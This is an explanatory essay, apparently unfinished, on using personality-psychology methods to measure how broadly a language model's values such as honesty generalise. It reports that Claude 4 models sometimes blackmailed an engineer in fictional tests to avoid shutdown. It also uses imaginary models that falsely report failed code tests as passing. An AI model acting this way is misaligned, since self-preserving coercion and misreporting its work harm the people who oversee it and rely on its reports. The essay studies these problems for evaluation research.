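# Trait Breadth and Cross-Situational Consistency: Using Personality Psychology to Measure How General a Language Model's Values Are

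## Traits, values and what it means for one to be general

Personality psychology studies lasting differences in how people think, feel and act. Psychologists have built tools to measure how far these differences carry over from one setting to another, and researchers now apply those tools to large language models, hoping to learn whether a value trained in one setting carries over to others. For example, a company might train a model to be honest with customers, so that it admits when a product is out of stock and mentions the cancellation fee. Later the company uses the same model as a programmer. The model writes some code, two tests fail, and it has to report the result, though none of its training covered such reports. If it mentions the failures, the training may have produced general honesty. If it writes that everything passed, the training produced something narrower, perhaps only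 a good manner with customers.

Anthropic's Claude 4 models showed a gap of this sort in fictional test scenarios, where they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to gaps in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat conversations. That training had been enough when people mostly chatted with the models, but not once the models worked as agents, using software tools on their own. People have similar gaps. *People Are Inconsistent*, part of a W. W. Norton personality textbook, includes the example of someone who is conscientious at work and sloppy at home.

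A situation is the set of circumstances in which an individual acts: who else is present, what the task is, which rules apply and what is at stake. For a language model, it also includes the tools it can use and all the text that came before.

### Traits and values

A trait is a lasting behavioural tendency that varies between people. A value is a standard or goal that guides choices. Someone can hold a value without having the trait of the same name. *Personality Traits and Personal Values*, by Parks-Leduc, Feldman and Bardi, gives the example of creativity. People have the trait only if they do creative things, but someone who values creativity thinks it important and would like to be creative, and may never produce anything. Across the 60 studies pooled in the paper, people's traits and values were consistently linked, but the links were generally not large.

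A psychologist can credit people with a value because they say they hold it, even if their conduct doesn't show it. We don't yet know whether a language model's statements about itself deserve the same credit, so it is safer to use a stricter standard and say that a model holds a value only to the extent that its choices follow it. Choices are most informative when they require giving something up. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) bases its tests on this idea, which comes from the psychologist Milton Rokeach. Each test describes a scenario in which two values favor different actions, and the model has to pick one. For example, telling the truth when a comforting falsehood would please the user is stronger evidence of honesty than telling it when there is no reason to lie.

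This convention brings values closer to traits, since both are now based on behaviour, but a model can still have a trait without the corresponding value. For example, a model that gives very short answers will state few falsehoods, and so has a tendency to avoid them, even if honesty never affects what it does.

The most widely used theory of values in psychology, by Shalom Schwartz, defines values as general. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) describes them as "desirable, transsituational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles in people's lives". "Transsituational" means that they hold across situations. Honesty, for example, may matter at work, at school, in sports or in politics, with family, friends or strangers. Schwartz uses this breadth to distinguish values from norms and attitudes, which usually concern particular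 actions, objects or situations. A value need not be active everywhere, because values influence action when they are relevant in the context and important to the actor, according to *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022).

In keeping with this definition, Schwartz's survey asks people to rate 56 specific values as guiding principles in their lives, without mentioning any setting. He distrusts questions that mention one. For instance, a well-known set of four survey items by Ronald Inglehart sorts people into materialists and postmaterialists partly by whether they choose "fighting rising prices" as a national goal. When other researchers replaced that item with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed substantially, and the direction of the change depended on whether unemployment or inflation was the problem at the time. Schwartz considers asking about many areas of life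 and looking for underlying consistencies, but decides against it because it takes too many questions for a general survey and the consistencies "may or may not be present".

Someone studying a language model needs to investigate whether a value such as honesty applies only in some situations. Schwartz's definition excludes narrow values, so honesty that extends only to customers would count as a norm or an attitude. A high rating for honesty in the abstract does not help either, because it carries no information about where honesty applies. Schwartz was not mistaken, since he wanted a short questionnaire for comparing nations, and studies in more than 65 countries support the distinctions among his ten basic values. But those studies concern how people's ratings of different values relate to one another. To find out how general a model's values are, researchers have to drop generality from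 the definition and measure it.

### Breadth, and what people mistake for it

The breadth of a trait or value is the range of situations in which it shapes behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) generated conversations to test and train fifteen desirable traits in twelve domains. In a health conversation, truthfulness could mean correcting an unsupported medical claim. In a report on a conflict, it could mean not being too sure who was responsible for an event, and in a scientific analysis, keeping measured results apart from assumed ones. A model that does all of this is more broadly truthful than one that only corrects medical claims.

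Strength, unlike breadth, is the weight a value has within a situation, or how much the model will give up for it. A model that tells customers the truth even when this loses a large sale has strong honesty in that situation, but it may still misreport its test results. Scores often blend strength with breadth. Liu and colleagues, for example, score a model on a value by averaging over all the conflicts that involve it. A score of 0.8 could come from a model that follows the value in four out of five conflicts of every kind, or from one that always follows it in four subject areas out of five and ignores it in the fifth. The average is good enough for many purposes, but it hides how differently these two models would behave in the fifth area.

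Temporal stability is the degree to which behaviour repeats when the same situation recurs. A model that misreports its test results every time is stable in this sense, but we can't infer from that how it treats customers. In people, temporal stability and cross-situational consistency do tend to go together. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, analysed reports from 42 people on 3,512 randomly chosen occasions and found that the responses that were more stable over time were also more consistent across situations. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (2024), which covers 2,875 Australian adults over two years, found that the values people considered more important tended to change less, while the stability of their traits hardly depended on how strong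 the traits were. These findings are about people, and we shouldn't assume they hold for a language model.

A model is robust to rewording if it behaves the same way when someone puts the same situation in other words. "Did every test pass?" and "Summarize the test run" concern the same facts and, from the same supervisor, the same stakes. If a model is honest in reply to only one of them, a tester who used one wording for coding and the other for customer service could mistake an effect of wording for an effect of the situation. Testers are probably more tempted to make the opposite error and count rewordings as new situations. A hundred paraphrases of one customer's question are still one situation, so a model can pass all hundred without any breadth. Telling a rewording from a new situation takes judgment, because a few added words can give the model a reason to lie, as in "The client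 is hoping for good news. Did every test pass?"

### Individuals by situations

Researchers measure how far a tendency carries over between situations by scoring several individuals in each of several situations. The table gives imaginary percentages of honest answers for four models in each of three kinds of work.

| Model | Customer questions | Contract summaries | Reports on its own code |
|---|---|---|---|
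| A | 98 | 90 | 60 |
| B | 94 | 98 | 50 |
| C | 90 | 86 | 45 |
| D | 86 | 94 | 25 |
| Average | 92 | 92 | 45 |

Variance measures how spread out a set of scores is by averaging their squared distances from the mean. On customer questions, the four models' scores differ from their average of 92 by 6, 2, −2 and −6 points, so the variance is (36 + 4 + 4 + 36) / 4 = 20. For the coding reports it is 162.5, because the models' scores differ much more.

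The correlation coefficient, *r*, measures whether individuals who score high in one column also score high in another. For each model, take its distance from the average in both columns and multiply the two. Then average these products over the *n* models and divide by the two standard deviations (the square roots of the variances):

$$r = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{s_x \, s_y}$$

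The result lies between −1 and +1, and a value near zero means that one column is no help in predicting the other along a straight line. For customer questions and coding reports the average product is 55, the standard deviations are about 4.47 and 12.75, and *r* comes to 0.96. (Four models are far too few for a real study; they keep the arithmetic short.)

So the models are almost perfectly consistent across these two kinds of work, even though average honesty falls from 92% to 45%. This is possible because cross-situational consistency is the degree to which individuals who show more of a behaviour in one situation also show more of it in another. It concerns their order and relative spacing, and the formula subtracts each column's average before comparing the columns. Psychologists call this rank-order or relative consistency. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, from the same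 textbook, uses talkativeness as an example. Almost everybody talks more at a party than in a queue at a government office, but the most talkative guest will probably be the most talkative person in the queue as well.

The contract summaries show the reverse. They have the same four scores as the customer questions but in a different order, so the average and variance are the same. The correlation between the two columns is zero, which comparing only the averages would miss.

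About 88% of the variance in all twelve scores comes from differences between the three kinds of work, about 6% from differences between the models' overall averages, and the remaining 6% from models doing better or worse in a particular kind of work than those averages would predict. Someone could cite this table to argue either that behaviour depends mostly on the situation or that some models are reliably more honest than others. Psychologists had a similar dispute about people for more than two decades.

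For language models I would not let the correlation decide the matter alone, and the table shows why.

Model A is the most honest of the four when it reports on code, but four in ten of its reports are false. A developer who wants to deploy model A needs to know that rate, which a correlation of 0.96 doesn't show. A correlation of zero can also mislead. Every model is honest at least 86% of the time on both customer questions and contract summaries, so honesty may well be shaping behaviour in both, and the models differ too little for their order to mean much. Evidence that a trait is broad has to include both how individuals rank and the level each one reaches.

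### How a language model acquires its tendencies

A language model takes in a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first pretrain it by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts a vast collection of text well. That text includes both honest and dishonest characters, and a pretrained model can continue the lines of either.

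Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, or on pairs of answers where one is better than the other. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many developers work from a written account of the character they want, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, from which Liu and colleagues drew 66 values. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that where post-training leaves a gap, a model tends to fall back on what it learned in pretraining.

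The company that deploys a model usually begins the conversation with a system prompt that describes the model's role and rules. This prompt can change the model's persona, the character it presents. In one of Anthropic's test scenarios, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, though the weights were identical. What a model learns under one system prompt may also carry over only partly to others, and experiments in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) suggest that the extent depends on the model's earlier training. Each row of the table above therefore has to stand for one trained model with one fixed system prompt, so that we don't mistake a change of persona for a change of situation.

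Finally, the software usually picks each token by sampling, which means drawing it at random according to the computed probabilities. The same model can therefore get the same request twice and report the failed tests only one of those times. This is why the table shows percentages and why testers repeat their questions. Repeating a question improves the estimate for that situation but doesn't test the model in new ones.

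Generality matters because developers can train on only a limited set of cases, while users keep finding new ones. Kutasov and colleagues state that nobody can list every scenario in which a model might misbehave. If a value is narrow, tests that resemble the training will make the model look safer than it is. Some researchers also ask whether a broad value is harder for later training to remove. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that models trained on a set of beneficial traits resisted harmful fine-tuning better than a comparison model did, but they have not isolated the cause.

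## How consistent people are across situations

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May set out to measure how broad children's honesty is. They gave more than 10,000 schoolchildren chances to cheat, steal and lie that seemed to carry no risk of getting caught, and secretly recorded what the children did. They tested each kind of dishonesty in several situations. A child could steal money at a party, during play or in a classroom, for example. If honesty were a broad trait, children who resisted one temptation should mostly have resisted the others too. But the correlations between tests ranged only from −.003 to .312, according to Krahe, in *Personality and Social Psychology*. Even at .312, scores on one test account for only about 10% of the variance in scores on another (the square of the correlation). Hartshorne and May concluded in 1928 that whether a child deceives depends mainly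 on the situation.

Like honesty, outgoingness was only weakly consistent across situations. Theodore Newcomb studied how outgoing 51 boys were in 21 situations at a summer camp, using daily records of behavior such as how much of the time a boy talked at meals. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) reports that the average correlation between situations was about .14, which shocked Newcomb.

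Gordon Allport, an early trait psychologist, objected in 1937 that Hartshorne and May had decided for the children which acts belonged together. A child might lie to escape punishment but have no reason to steal, because she gets plenty of pocket money. Her conduct would look inconsistent to the researchers even though it followed a steady pattern. Allport wanted psychologists to study each person's own pattern. His objection has some force, but it doesn't show that honesty is a broad trait, because a child who lies whenever she fears punishment isn't broadly honest, even if she follows a steady pattern.

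### Mischel's challenge

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed the evidence and argued that correlations between a personality score and behaviour, or between behaviour in one situation and behaviour in another, seldom exceed about .30. Some later critics put the limit at .40. Apart from certain intellectual abilities, Mischel saw little support for broad traits. Psychologists who went further and held that situations matter much more than personality became known as situationists.

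Many readers thought the book was an attempt to abolish the study of personality. Mischel later wrote that he was actually criticizing researchers for looking for consistency in the wrong places. They assumed that a conscientious person would be more conscientious than others in nearly every situation, and when the data didn't show this, they had no other kind of consistency to look for.

The two sides disagreed partly because they trusted different kinds of data. Jack Block pointed out in 1977 that people look consistent when acquaintances rate them, while objective laboratory tests give erratic results. Situationists replied that raters may impose a consistency that isn't there, since people like to organize what they see into traits. A more charitable explanation is that a rater remembers many occasions, while a laboratory test usually covers one.

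### What averaging can do

Seymour Epstein tested this explanation in four studies published in 1979. In the first, people reported their emotions every day for a month. For six pleasant emotions, the average correlation between the first day and the second was .36. When Epstein averaged each person's reports over the odd days and over the even days, the two averages correlated at .88. He saw the same pattern when acquaintances recorded people's sociable and impulsive acts for fourteen days, and with objective measures from heart rate to borrowing a pencil from the tutor. In the fourth study, behaviour averaged over fourteen days also correlated substantially with scores on standard personality questionnaires.

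A formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown worked out early in the twentieth century predicts this gain. Suppose that *k* tests each have a variance of 1 and that every pair of them correlates at *r*. A person's total over the *k* tests then has a variance of *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*, because each test adds its own variance of 1 plus a covariance of *r* with each of the *k* − 1 others. A second set of *k* similar tests has a total with the same variance, and the covariance between the two totals is *k*²*r*. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between the totals, which is the reliability of the composite score:

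$$\frac{k^2 r}{k + k(k-1)r} = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Nine honesty tests with a mean correlation of .23, which is within the range that Hartshorne and May found, have a composite reliability of (9 × .23) / (1 + 8 × .23) = 2.07 / 2.84, or about .73. Epstein's emotion data fit the formula closely. Given a starting correlation of .36, the formula predicts that averages over fourteen days will correlate at .89, and his correlated at .88.

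The same assumptions also determine how well a composite predicts one new test. That correlation is the square root of *r* times the composite reliability. For tests that correlate at .23, the two figures grow very differently:

| Number of tests averaged | Correlation with another set of the same size | Correlation with one new test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .23 | .23 |
| 3 | .47 | .33 |
| 9 | .73 | .41 |
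| 30 | .90 | .45 |
| 100 | .97 | .47 |

The average's correlation with a single new test can't exceed √.23, or about .48, however many tests are averaged. A school could therefore use such tests to rank its pupils reliably on overall honesty and still be unable to predict well who will cheat on a given occasion.

David Buss and Kenneth Craik found a similar contrast in 1980, when they asked people how often they had performed each of 100 dominant acts. Questionnaire scores for dominance correlated at only about .10 to .20 with single acts. With a total over the 25 most typical acts, scores on two standard scales correlated at between .31 and .67. (People were reporting their own past behaviour, so the correlations may partly reflect how they like to describe themselves.)

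A reliable composite score does not show that a trait is broad. A hundred tests that correlate at only .05 with one another have a composite reliability of .84, even though they have little in common. This matters for language models because testers can easily add a hundred more questions. The choice of tests matters too. Nine classroom tests can give a reliable score for honesty in classrooms, but they can't be used to measure honesty on the playground, however the results are combined.

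### Days are not situations

Epstein averaged over days, and students face much the same situations from one day to the next, so he mainly showed that behaviour is stable over time, which was compatible with Mischel's position. Mischel and Philip Peake made this argument in 1982, with a study of 63 students at Carleton College. Researchers repeatedly observed how conscientiously the students behaved in classrooms, dormitories, the library and elsewhere over a semester. Undergraduates had chosen the behaviours and settings beforehand, which partly answers Allport's worry about researchers imposing their own categories. Averaging over occasions made behaviour much more stable within one type of situation, but did not make it much more consistent across different types.

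Averaging repeated observations reduces chance variation within each situation, but it doesn't make people's typical behavior more consistent across situations. Suppose that students' typical conscientiousness in the library correlates at .40 with their typical conscientiousness in their dormitories, and that a single observation in either place has a reliability of .36. Single observations in the two places should then correlate at .40 × .36, or about .14. Averaging enough observations to reach a reliability of .88 raises the correlation to .35, and further averaging could not raise it above .40.

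James Conley, and separately Sampo Paunonen and Douglas Jackson, reanalysed Mischel and Peake's Carleton data and got substantially higher cross-situational consistency than Mischel and Peake had. Diener and Larsen also found higher consistency. Their students recorded what they were doing and how they felt, so the researchers could compare work with recreation, company with solitude, and novel situations with typical ones. Single responses were rarely very consistent, but average levels tended to be highly stable and highly consistent. However, these were mostly reports of feelings, which Diener and Larsen had expected to be more consistent than overt behaviour. Krahe concludes that averaging can strengthen the evidence for consistency as well as stability. That seems right, but how much it helps depends on what researchers measure and which situations they compare.

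In 1974, Daryl Bem and Andrea Allen suggested that a given trait may apply only to some people, and that including everyone else lowers the correlations. Psychologists could then ask people how consistent they are and look for the trait only in those who say they are consistent. Bem and Allen's own data gave this idea some support, but later studies have given it little. At Carleton, students who considered themselves consistently conscientious were no more consistent across situations than the others. They were more stable within each type of situation, and may have had that in mind when they described themselves. A later meta-analysis of eight studies found at best weak support for a link between how consistent people say they are and how consistent they actually are.

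### How small is a correlation of .40?

Several of Mischel's critics accepted his ceiling but denied that it was low. If half the people in a group score high on a trait and half the group later show some behaviour, a correlation of .40 means that predictions from the trait are right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a correlation of .30, they are right 65% of the time. That accuracy could save money for an employer choosing people for expensive training. It is less reassuring when the behaviour is rare and serious, because the calculation assumes an even split.

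David Funder and Daniel Ozer compared the ceiling with the size of situational effects, in a paper of 1983. Social psychologists usually reported whether a change in the situation had a statistically significant effect, so few people had asked how large these effects were on the scale that personality psychologists used. Funder and Ozer went back to some of the most famous experiments and converted the results into correlations. Ignoring the signs, they got the following:

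| What changed in the situation | Behaviour | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the incentive | Changing one's attitude | .36 |
| Being in a hurry | Helping | .39 |
| Number of bystanders | Helping | .38 |
| Isolation of the victim | Obeying orders to give shocks | .42 |
| Closeness of the authority figure | Obeying orders to give shocks | .36 |

People remember these classic experiments partly because the effects were large. W. W. Norton's textbook cites a broad review that put the typical effect in social psychology at .21, with about two thirds of effects between .06 and .36.

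If a correlation of .40 is too small for traits to matter, then situations don't matter either, because their effects are just as small. Low correlations therefore don't show that situations matter more than traits. But the comparison doesn't show that traits are broad, because .40 is the same size whatever it is compared with. The comparison also has a technical weakness, which is that the size of a situational effect depends on how different the experimenter makes the conditions. For example, offering people a slightly larger payment would give a very different correlation from offering them an enormous one.

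Situational effects and consistency can both be large, because situational effects concern averages, while consistency concerns how people rank relative to one another. In the earlier example of four imaginary models, the kind of work had a large effect, and the correlation was still .96.

### If–then profiles

Averaging a person's behavior over situations treats the differences between situations as noise. Mischel thought that some of this variation reflected the person's personality. He gives the example of two people with the same overall level of aggression. One is aggressive towards people he has power over and friendly to those who have power over him, and the other does the reverse. Averaging would hide this difference.

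Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright tested the idea at a residential summer camp for children with behaviour problems, and published their main analysis in 1994. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, describe the study in detail. Observers followed children aged 7 to 13 for six weeks, for an average of 167 hours per child. The researchers didn't want to classify situations by place, such as the dining hall or the woodwork class, because a child may meet both teasing and praise in either. They first asked children and staff to describe individual campers, and noted the conditions people added, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". Two features stood out, namely whether an encounter was pleasant or unpleasant and whether it involved an adult or another child. From these the researchers chose five situations:

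- another child teases, provokes or threatens the child
- an adult warns the child
- an adult punishes the child with time out
- another child makes a friendly approach
- an adult praises the child

For each situation, the researchers worked out how far a child's behaviour was above or below the camp average, in standard deviations. This removes the situation's effect on everyone, so a child doesn't seem distinctive merely for being more aggressive when teased than when praised. The five scores form the child's profile. The researchers then split the encounters into two samples and correlated each child's profile in one sample with their profile in the other. If the remaining differences between situations were only noise, these correlations should average zero.

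The stability of the children's profiles averaged .47 for verbal aggression, .41 for compliance, .28 for whining and .19 for friendly, helpful talk. All four averages were statistically significant. One child was far more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult warned him, but less aggressive than average when another child approached him in a friendly way. Another child showed almost the opposite pattern. Profiles for verbal aggression and compliance were about as stable when the researchers used only the three unpleasant situations, so the children were responding to more than whether an encounter was pleasant or unpleasant. For whining and friendly talk, the results from those three situations were not significant.

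Mischel and Shoda call such patterns if–then profiles. For example, *if* an adult warns this child, *then* he becomes aggressive. They attribute these profiles to differences in how people interpret situations, what they expect, feel and want, and what they are able to do. One child may take a warning as an insult and another as help. Mischel and Shoda also reanalysed the Carleton data and found that profiles were fairly stable (close to .5) in students who thought of themselves as consistent, and hardly stable at all in the rest. The students who thought they were consistent may therefore have noticed a familiar pattern in their behaviour rather than uniform conduct.

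The camp study is good evidence that a person's departures from their own average can recur, but not that most of them do. A mean correlation of .47 leaves plenty of room for chance, and .19 leaves much more. The children were at the camp because of problems with aggression and self-control, and their profiles may be sharper than other children's. Still, the result changes how to interpret a low cross-situational correlation, since people who behave at random and people with steady but different profiles can both produce one. To tell them apart, a researcher has to observe each person several times in each situation.

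### Traits as distributions

William Fleeson approached the dispute by recording how people behaved in daily life. In his studies, people carried a small device for a few weeks and rated their current behaviour several times a day, from 1 to 7, on each of five broad traits such as extraversion. Each rating records a state, which is the person's level of behaviour at that moment. Over time, a person's ratings on a trait form a distribution that shows how often they acted at each level.

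Fleeson's *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* reports that the typical person's behaviour varied more between occasions than average behaviour varied between people, and about as much as the person's emotions did. In later work with Patrick Gallagher, quoted in *How Stable, Really?*, Fleeson found that "the typical individual routinely and regularly expressed most levels of most states", so introverts regularly act like extraverts. Yet when Fleeson averaged each person's behaviour over a week, those averages typically correlated at around .9 with the averages for another week. He concluded that both sides of the debate were partly right, the situationists about single moments and the trait psychologists about long-run averages.

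The Spearman–Brown formula shows that Mischel's and Fleeson's findings are compatible, because they involve different values of *k*, the number of observations averaged. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* reports that differences between people account for 18% to 33% of the variance in momentary states. If so, two random moments from the same person should correlate at about .18 to .33, which is roughly Mischel's ceiling. Someone who reports five times a day makes 35 reports a week, and averages over 35 reports should correlate at between .88 and .95 from one week to the next, which fits what Fleeson found.

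Fleeson and Eranda Jayawickreme developed this into Whole Trait Theory, which defines a trait as a person's whole distribution of states. *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being* applies the theory to traits of character and explains that both the average and the spread describe the person. People differ reliably in how variable they are. For example, one extravert may be lively nearly all the time, while another alternates between being quiet and loud.

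Even a correlation of .9 does not show that people are consistent across situations. Most people spend one week much like the next, with the same colleagues, family and chores, and part of the stability may come from this routine. A distribution also leaves out the situation in which each state occurred. If–then profiles keep that information, but they require many more observations and a decision about which situations to distinguish.

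### Strong and weak situations

Some situations leave little room for personality. Nearly all drivers stop at a red light, so watching them there won't show who is cautious. Watching them on an empty road with no speed limit would show more. Psychologists call a situation strong if norms or rules heavily constrain behaviour, and weak if they leave people more choice. Krahe cites experiments by Thomas Monson and colleagues (1982), in which introversion and extraversion predicted behaviour better when people were under less pressure to act introverted or extraverted.

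Situational strength is one reason why consistency studies disagree. If one of two situations is so strong that people all behave alike in it, the correlation between their behaviour in the two will be low even if the trait is broad, because there are hardly any individual differences to carry over. Good conduct in a strong situation is also weak evidence of a value. A language model whose system prompt orders it to list every failed test may report honestly because of the order, so its reports when the prompt doesn't mention failures are more informative. Researchers can't call a situation strong just because the trait didn't show up. They need separate evidence, such as how much people's behaviour varies in that situation.

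### The dispute in ethics

Philosophers took up these studies in the late 1990s. In the Aristotelian tradition, a virtue such as honesty or compassion is a stable part of someone's character that shows in every situation that calls for it. John Doris argued in 1998 that the psychological evidence doesn't support global traits of this kind and supports at most local ones. For example, someone might be honest in examinations but not about money. Gilbert Harman went further in 1999 and doubted whether people have character traits in the ordinary sense at all.

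*Aristotelian Moral Psychology and the Situationist Challenge* traces the challenge largely to Hartshorne and May's study and three others. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments (1963), many ordinary people followed orders to give what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. Alice Isen and Paula Levin (1972) found that people who had just come across a coin in a telephone booth were more likely to help a stranger. John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973) sent theology students past a man who seemed to need help, and those in a hurry stopped less often.

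The last three studies are weaker evidence for local traits than they look. The experimenters observed each participant in one version of the situation and compared groups. They could show that small changes affect how many people help, but not whether the people who help in one situation also help in another. Of the four studies, only Hartshorne and May's tested the same individuals in several situations.

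Some defenders of virtue use Epstein's argument and reply that a virtue is a tendency over many occasions, which no single act can refute. This answers Harman's strongest claim, but Doris can accept it. A child may rank as the most honest in the school on test after test and still cheat on a third of them, and Aristotle would not have called that child honest.

Others reply that virtue was always supposed to be rare, so it is no surprise that most people behave badly in these experiments. This reply is consistent with the evidence, and some of Milgram's participants did refuse to go on. But its defenders must accept that ordinary people mostly lack virtues, and the theory becomes hard to test unless researchers can identify the virtuous few beforehand.

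Rachana Kamtekar and others object that the experiments count outward acts, whereas virtue concerns the reasons behind them. A student who hurries past a stranger may be thinking of the people he promised to meet. Gopal Sreenivasan makes a point close to Allport's, that a child may not see pocketing stray coins as stealing. Nancy Snow builds on the camp study to suggest that people's traits can be general across situations that mean the same to them, even if an observer would group those situations differently.

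Snow's suggestion seems the most promising of these because researchers can test it by finding out how people interpret a set of situations and then checking whether their behaviour follows those interpretations. A drawback is that somebody who is honest only where he thinks honesty matters may count as consistent, even if he thinks it matters almost nowhere. For anyone who relies on his word, the range of situations in which he is honest matters more than this kind of consistency.

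The philosophers also set a higher standard than the rank-order consistency that psychologists mostly measure, because the virtue of honesty requires a person to be highly honest in every situation.

### What is settled about people

Both sides now accept that correlations between single acts in different situations are usually low but above zero. Mischel and Shoda call this widely accepted but say psychologists still disagree about what it means. Both sides also accept that a person's average behaviour is very stable from week to week. Hardly anyone still argues that personality is an illusion, or that a trait makes people act the same way everywhere.

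Researchers agree less about how much averaging raises consistency across different kinds of situation than about how much it raises stability within one kind. Different researchers drew opposite conclusions from the Carleton data. Human traits also have no single breadth, because consistency depends on the trait, the people, the situations and the number of observations. Even Epstein's averages were not stable for everyone. When he calculated the reliability of pleasant emotions separately for each person, it ranged from .13 to .95.

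These results show that to measure how consistent language models are, researchers need to observe each model repeatedly, in situations that differ in ways that matter to the behaviour. They can compare agents across tasks in the same way. Whether they should combine their measurements into one broad score or keep several narrow ones depends partly on what they want to predict. The results don't provide an estimate of how consistent a language model will be.

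## Broad and narrow measures and what each predicts

Anyone who writes a personality test has to decide how to use a limited number of questions. Twenty questions about tidy desks, rooms and calendars would measure orderliness precisely, but orderliness is only one part of conscientiousness. If the test also covers persistence, caution, ambition and keeping promises, only four questions remain for each part. Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser described this tradeoff in *Psychological Tests and Personnel Decisions*, and psychologists call it the bandwidth–fidelity dilemma. Bandwidth is how much a test covers, and fidelity is how precisely it measures any one part. Cronbach and Gleser thought the best compromise between the two depends on the decision the test is used to make.

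Spreading a fixed number of questions over several parts of a trait makes the total score less reliable. Suppose that two questions about the same part of conscientiousness correlate at .25, and two questions about different parts at .10. By the Spearman–Brown formula, twenty questions on orderliness then have a reliability of .87, and four have a reliability of .57. If the twenty questions are instead divided equally among five parts, the variance of the total is 20 × (1 + 3 × .25 + 16 × .10) = 67, because each question has a variance of 1 and correlates with three others on its own part and sixteen on other parts. The covariance of this total with the total of a second test of the same design is 20 × (4 × .25 + 16 × .10) = 52. The reliability of the total is therefore 52/67, or about .78, which is higher than that of four questions on orderliness but lower than that of twenty.

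Asking a language model extra questions takes little effort, but building realistic situations still takes a lot. To find out whether a model reports failed tests honestly, for example, researchers have to set up a programming task in which tests fail, which leaves them less time to build situations in medicine or law.

### From single acts to broad domains

Hans Eysenck proposed in 1947 that personality has four levels. *Hierarchical Organization of Personality and Prediction of Behavior* (Paunonen, 1998) illustrates them with conscientiousness. At the bottom are single acts, such as filing a letter. Regularly filing letters on the day they arrive is a habit. Related habits make up a narrow trait such as orderliness, and several narrow traits make up the broad trait of conscientiousness.

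Conscientiousness is one of the Big Five, the most widely used set of broad traits, or domains. The others are extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety, anger and low mood) and openness to experience. Each domain contains narrower traits called facets. The NEO inventory, a questionnaire by Paul Costa and Robert McCrae, has six facets for each domain, so it gives 30 narrow scores as well as five broad ones. A rival system, HEXACO, has a sixth domain, honesty-humility.

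Colin DeYoung and colleagues put two intermediate traits between each domain and its facets. For conscientiousness, these are industriousness and orderliness. *Bottom Up Construction of a Personality Taxonomy* adds "nuances" below the facets. Nuances are the lowest level at which answers still carry reliable information that other questions don't, and there are probably thousands of them.

The trait hierarchy is neater than the data, since one trait can belong to several domains. Lewis Goldberg compared trait words to stars scattered across the night sky, and Costa and McCrae admitted that the choice of facets seems somewhat arbitrary.

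A trait's place in the hierarchy depends on how many kinds of behaviour it includes, not how many situations it appears in. Orderliness is narrower than conscientiousness, but a person can be orderly everywhere or only at the office. Some researchers define facets by situation, for example by measuring motivation separately for each school subject. *50 Facets of a Trait*, a journal editorial, recommends that they make clear whether they mean a narrower trait or a combination of a trait and how a person sees the situation. "Honesty with customers" is ambiguous in the same way for a language model. If a model is honest with customers but not in test reports, it may have a separate tendency to be honest with customers, or it may have a general tendency to be honest but not treat a test report as a situation that calls for honesty.

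### Matching the measure to the target

Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued in the 1970s that a predictor should be as broad as the behaviour it predicts. They were writing about attitudes but extended the principle to traits. Paunonen gives the example of bedroom neatness, which a measure of orderliness would probably predict better than a measure of conscientiousness. The broader measure would probably be better at predicting a roommate's rating of someone's overall conscientiousness.

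An imaginary trait with four facets shows why. Each facet has a variance of 1 and correlates at .4 with the other three. Each facet also correlates at .5 with one behaviour of its own and is related to the other behaviours only through their facets. A facet therefore correlates at .4 × .5 = .2 with another facet's behaviour, and any two behaviours correlate at .5 × .4 × .5 = .1.

The broad score is the sum of the four facets, and its variance is 4 + 12 × .4 = 8.8. Its covariance with any one behaviour is .5 + 3 × .2 = 1.1, so the correlation is 1.1/√8.8, or .37. The matching facet alone correlates with the behaviour at .50. The other three facets add nothing to this prediction, and including them in the sum lowers the correlation.

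The sum of all four behaviours has a variance of 4 + 12 × .1 = 5.2. A single facet has a covariance of 1.1 with this sum, so their correlation is 1.1/√5.2, or .48. The broad score has a covariance of 4.4 with the sum, so their correlation is 4.4/√(8.8 × 5.2), or .65.

| Predictor | Correlation with one behaviour | Correlation with the sum of all four |
|---|---|---|
| The facet for that behaviour | .50 | .48 |
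| Broad score | .37 | .65 |

The principle also holds for outcomes of intermediate breadth. The sum of two behaviours correlates at .56 with the two corresponding facets together, compared with .50 for the broad score and .47 for one facet.

Suppose the four facets are honesty in four kinds of work. The broad score better predicts how honest a model will be over a year of mixed use, but for a company that will use the model only for programming, honesty in programming is the better predictor. How much accuracy the company would lose by using the broad score depends on how strongly the facets correlate. If they correlated at .9 instead of .4, the broad score would predict a single behaviour at .48, almost as well as the facet does. If they were uncorrelated, it would predict the behaviour at only .25. The choice between broad and narrow measures therefore matters most when the trait is not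 very general, and the tester is usually trying to find out how general it is.

### The dispute over hiring

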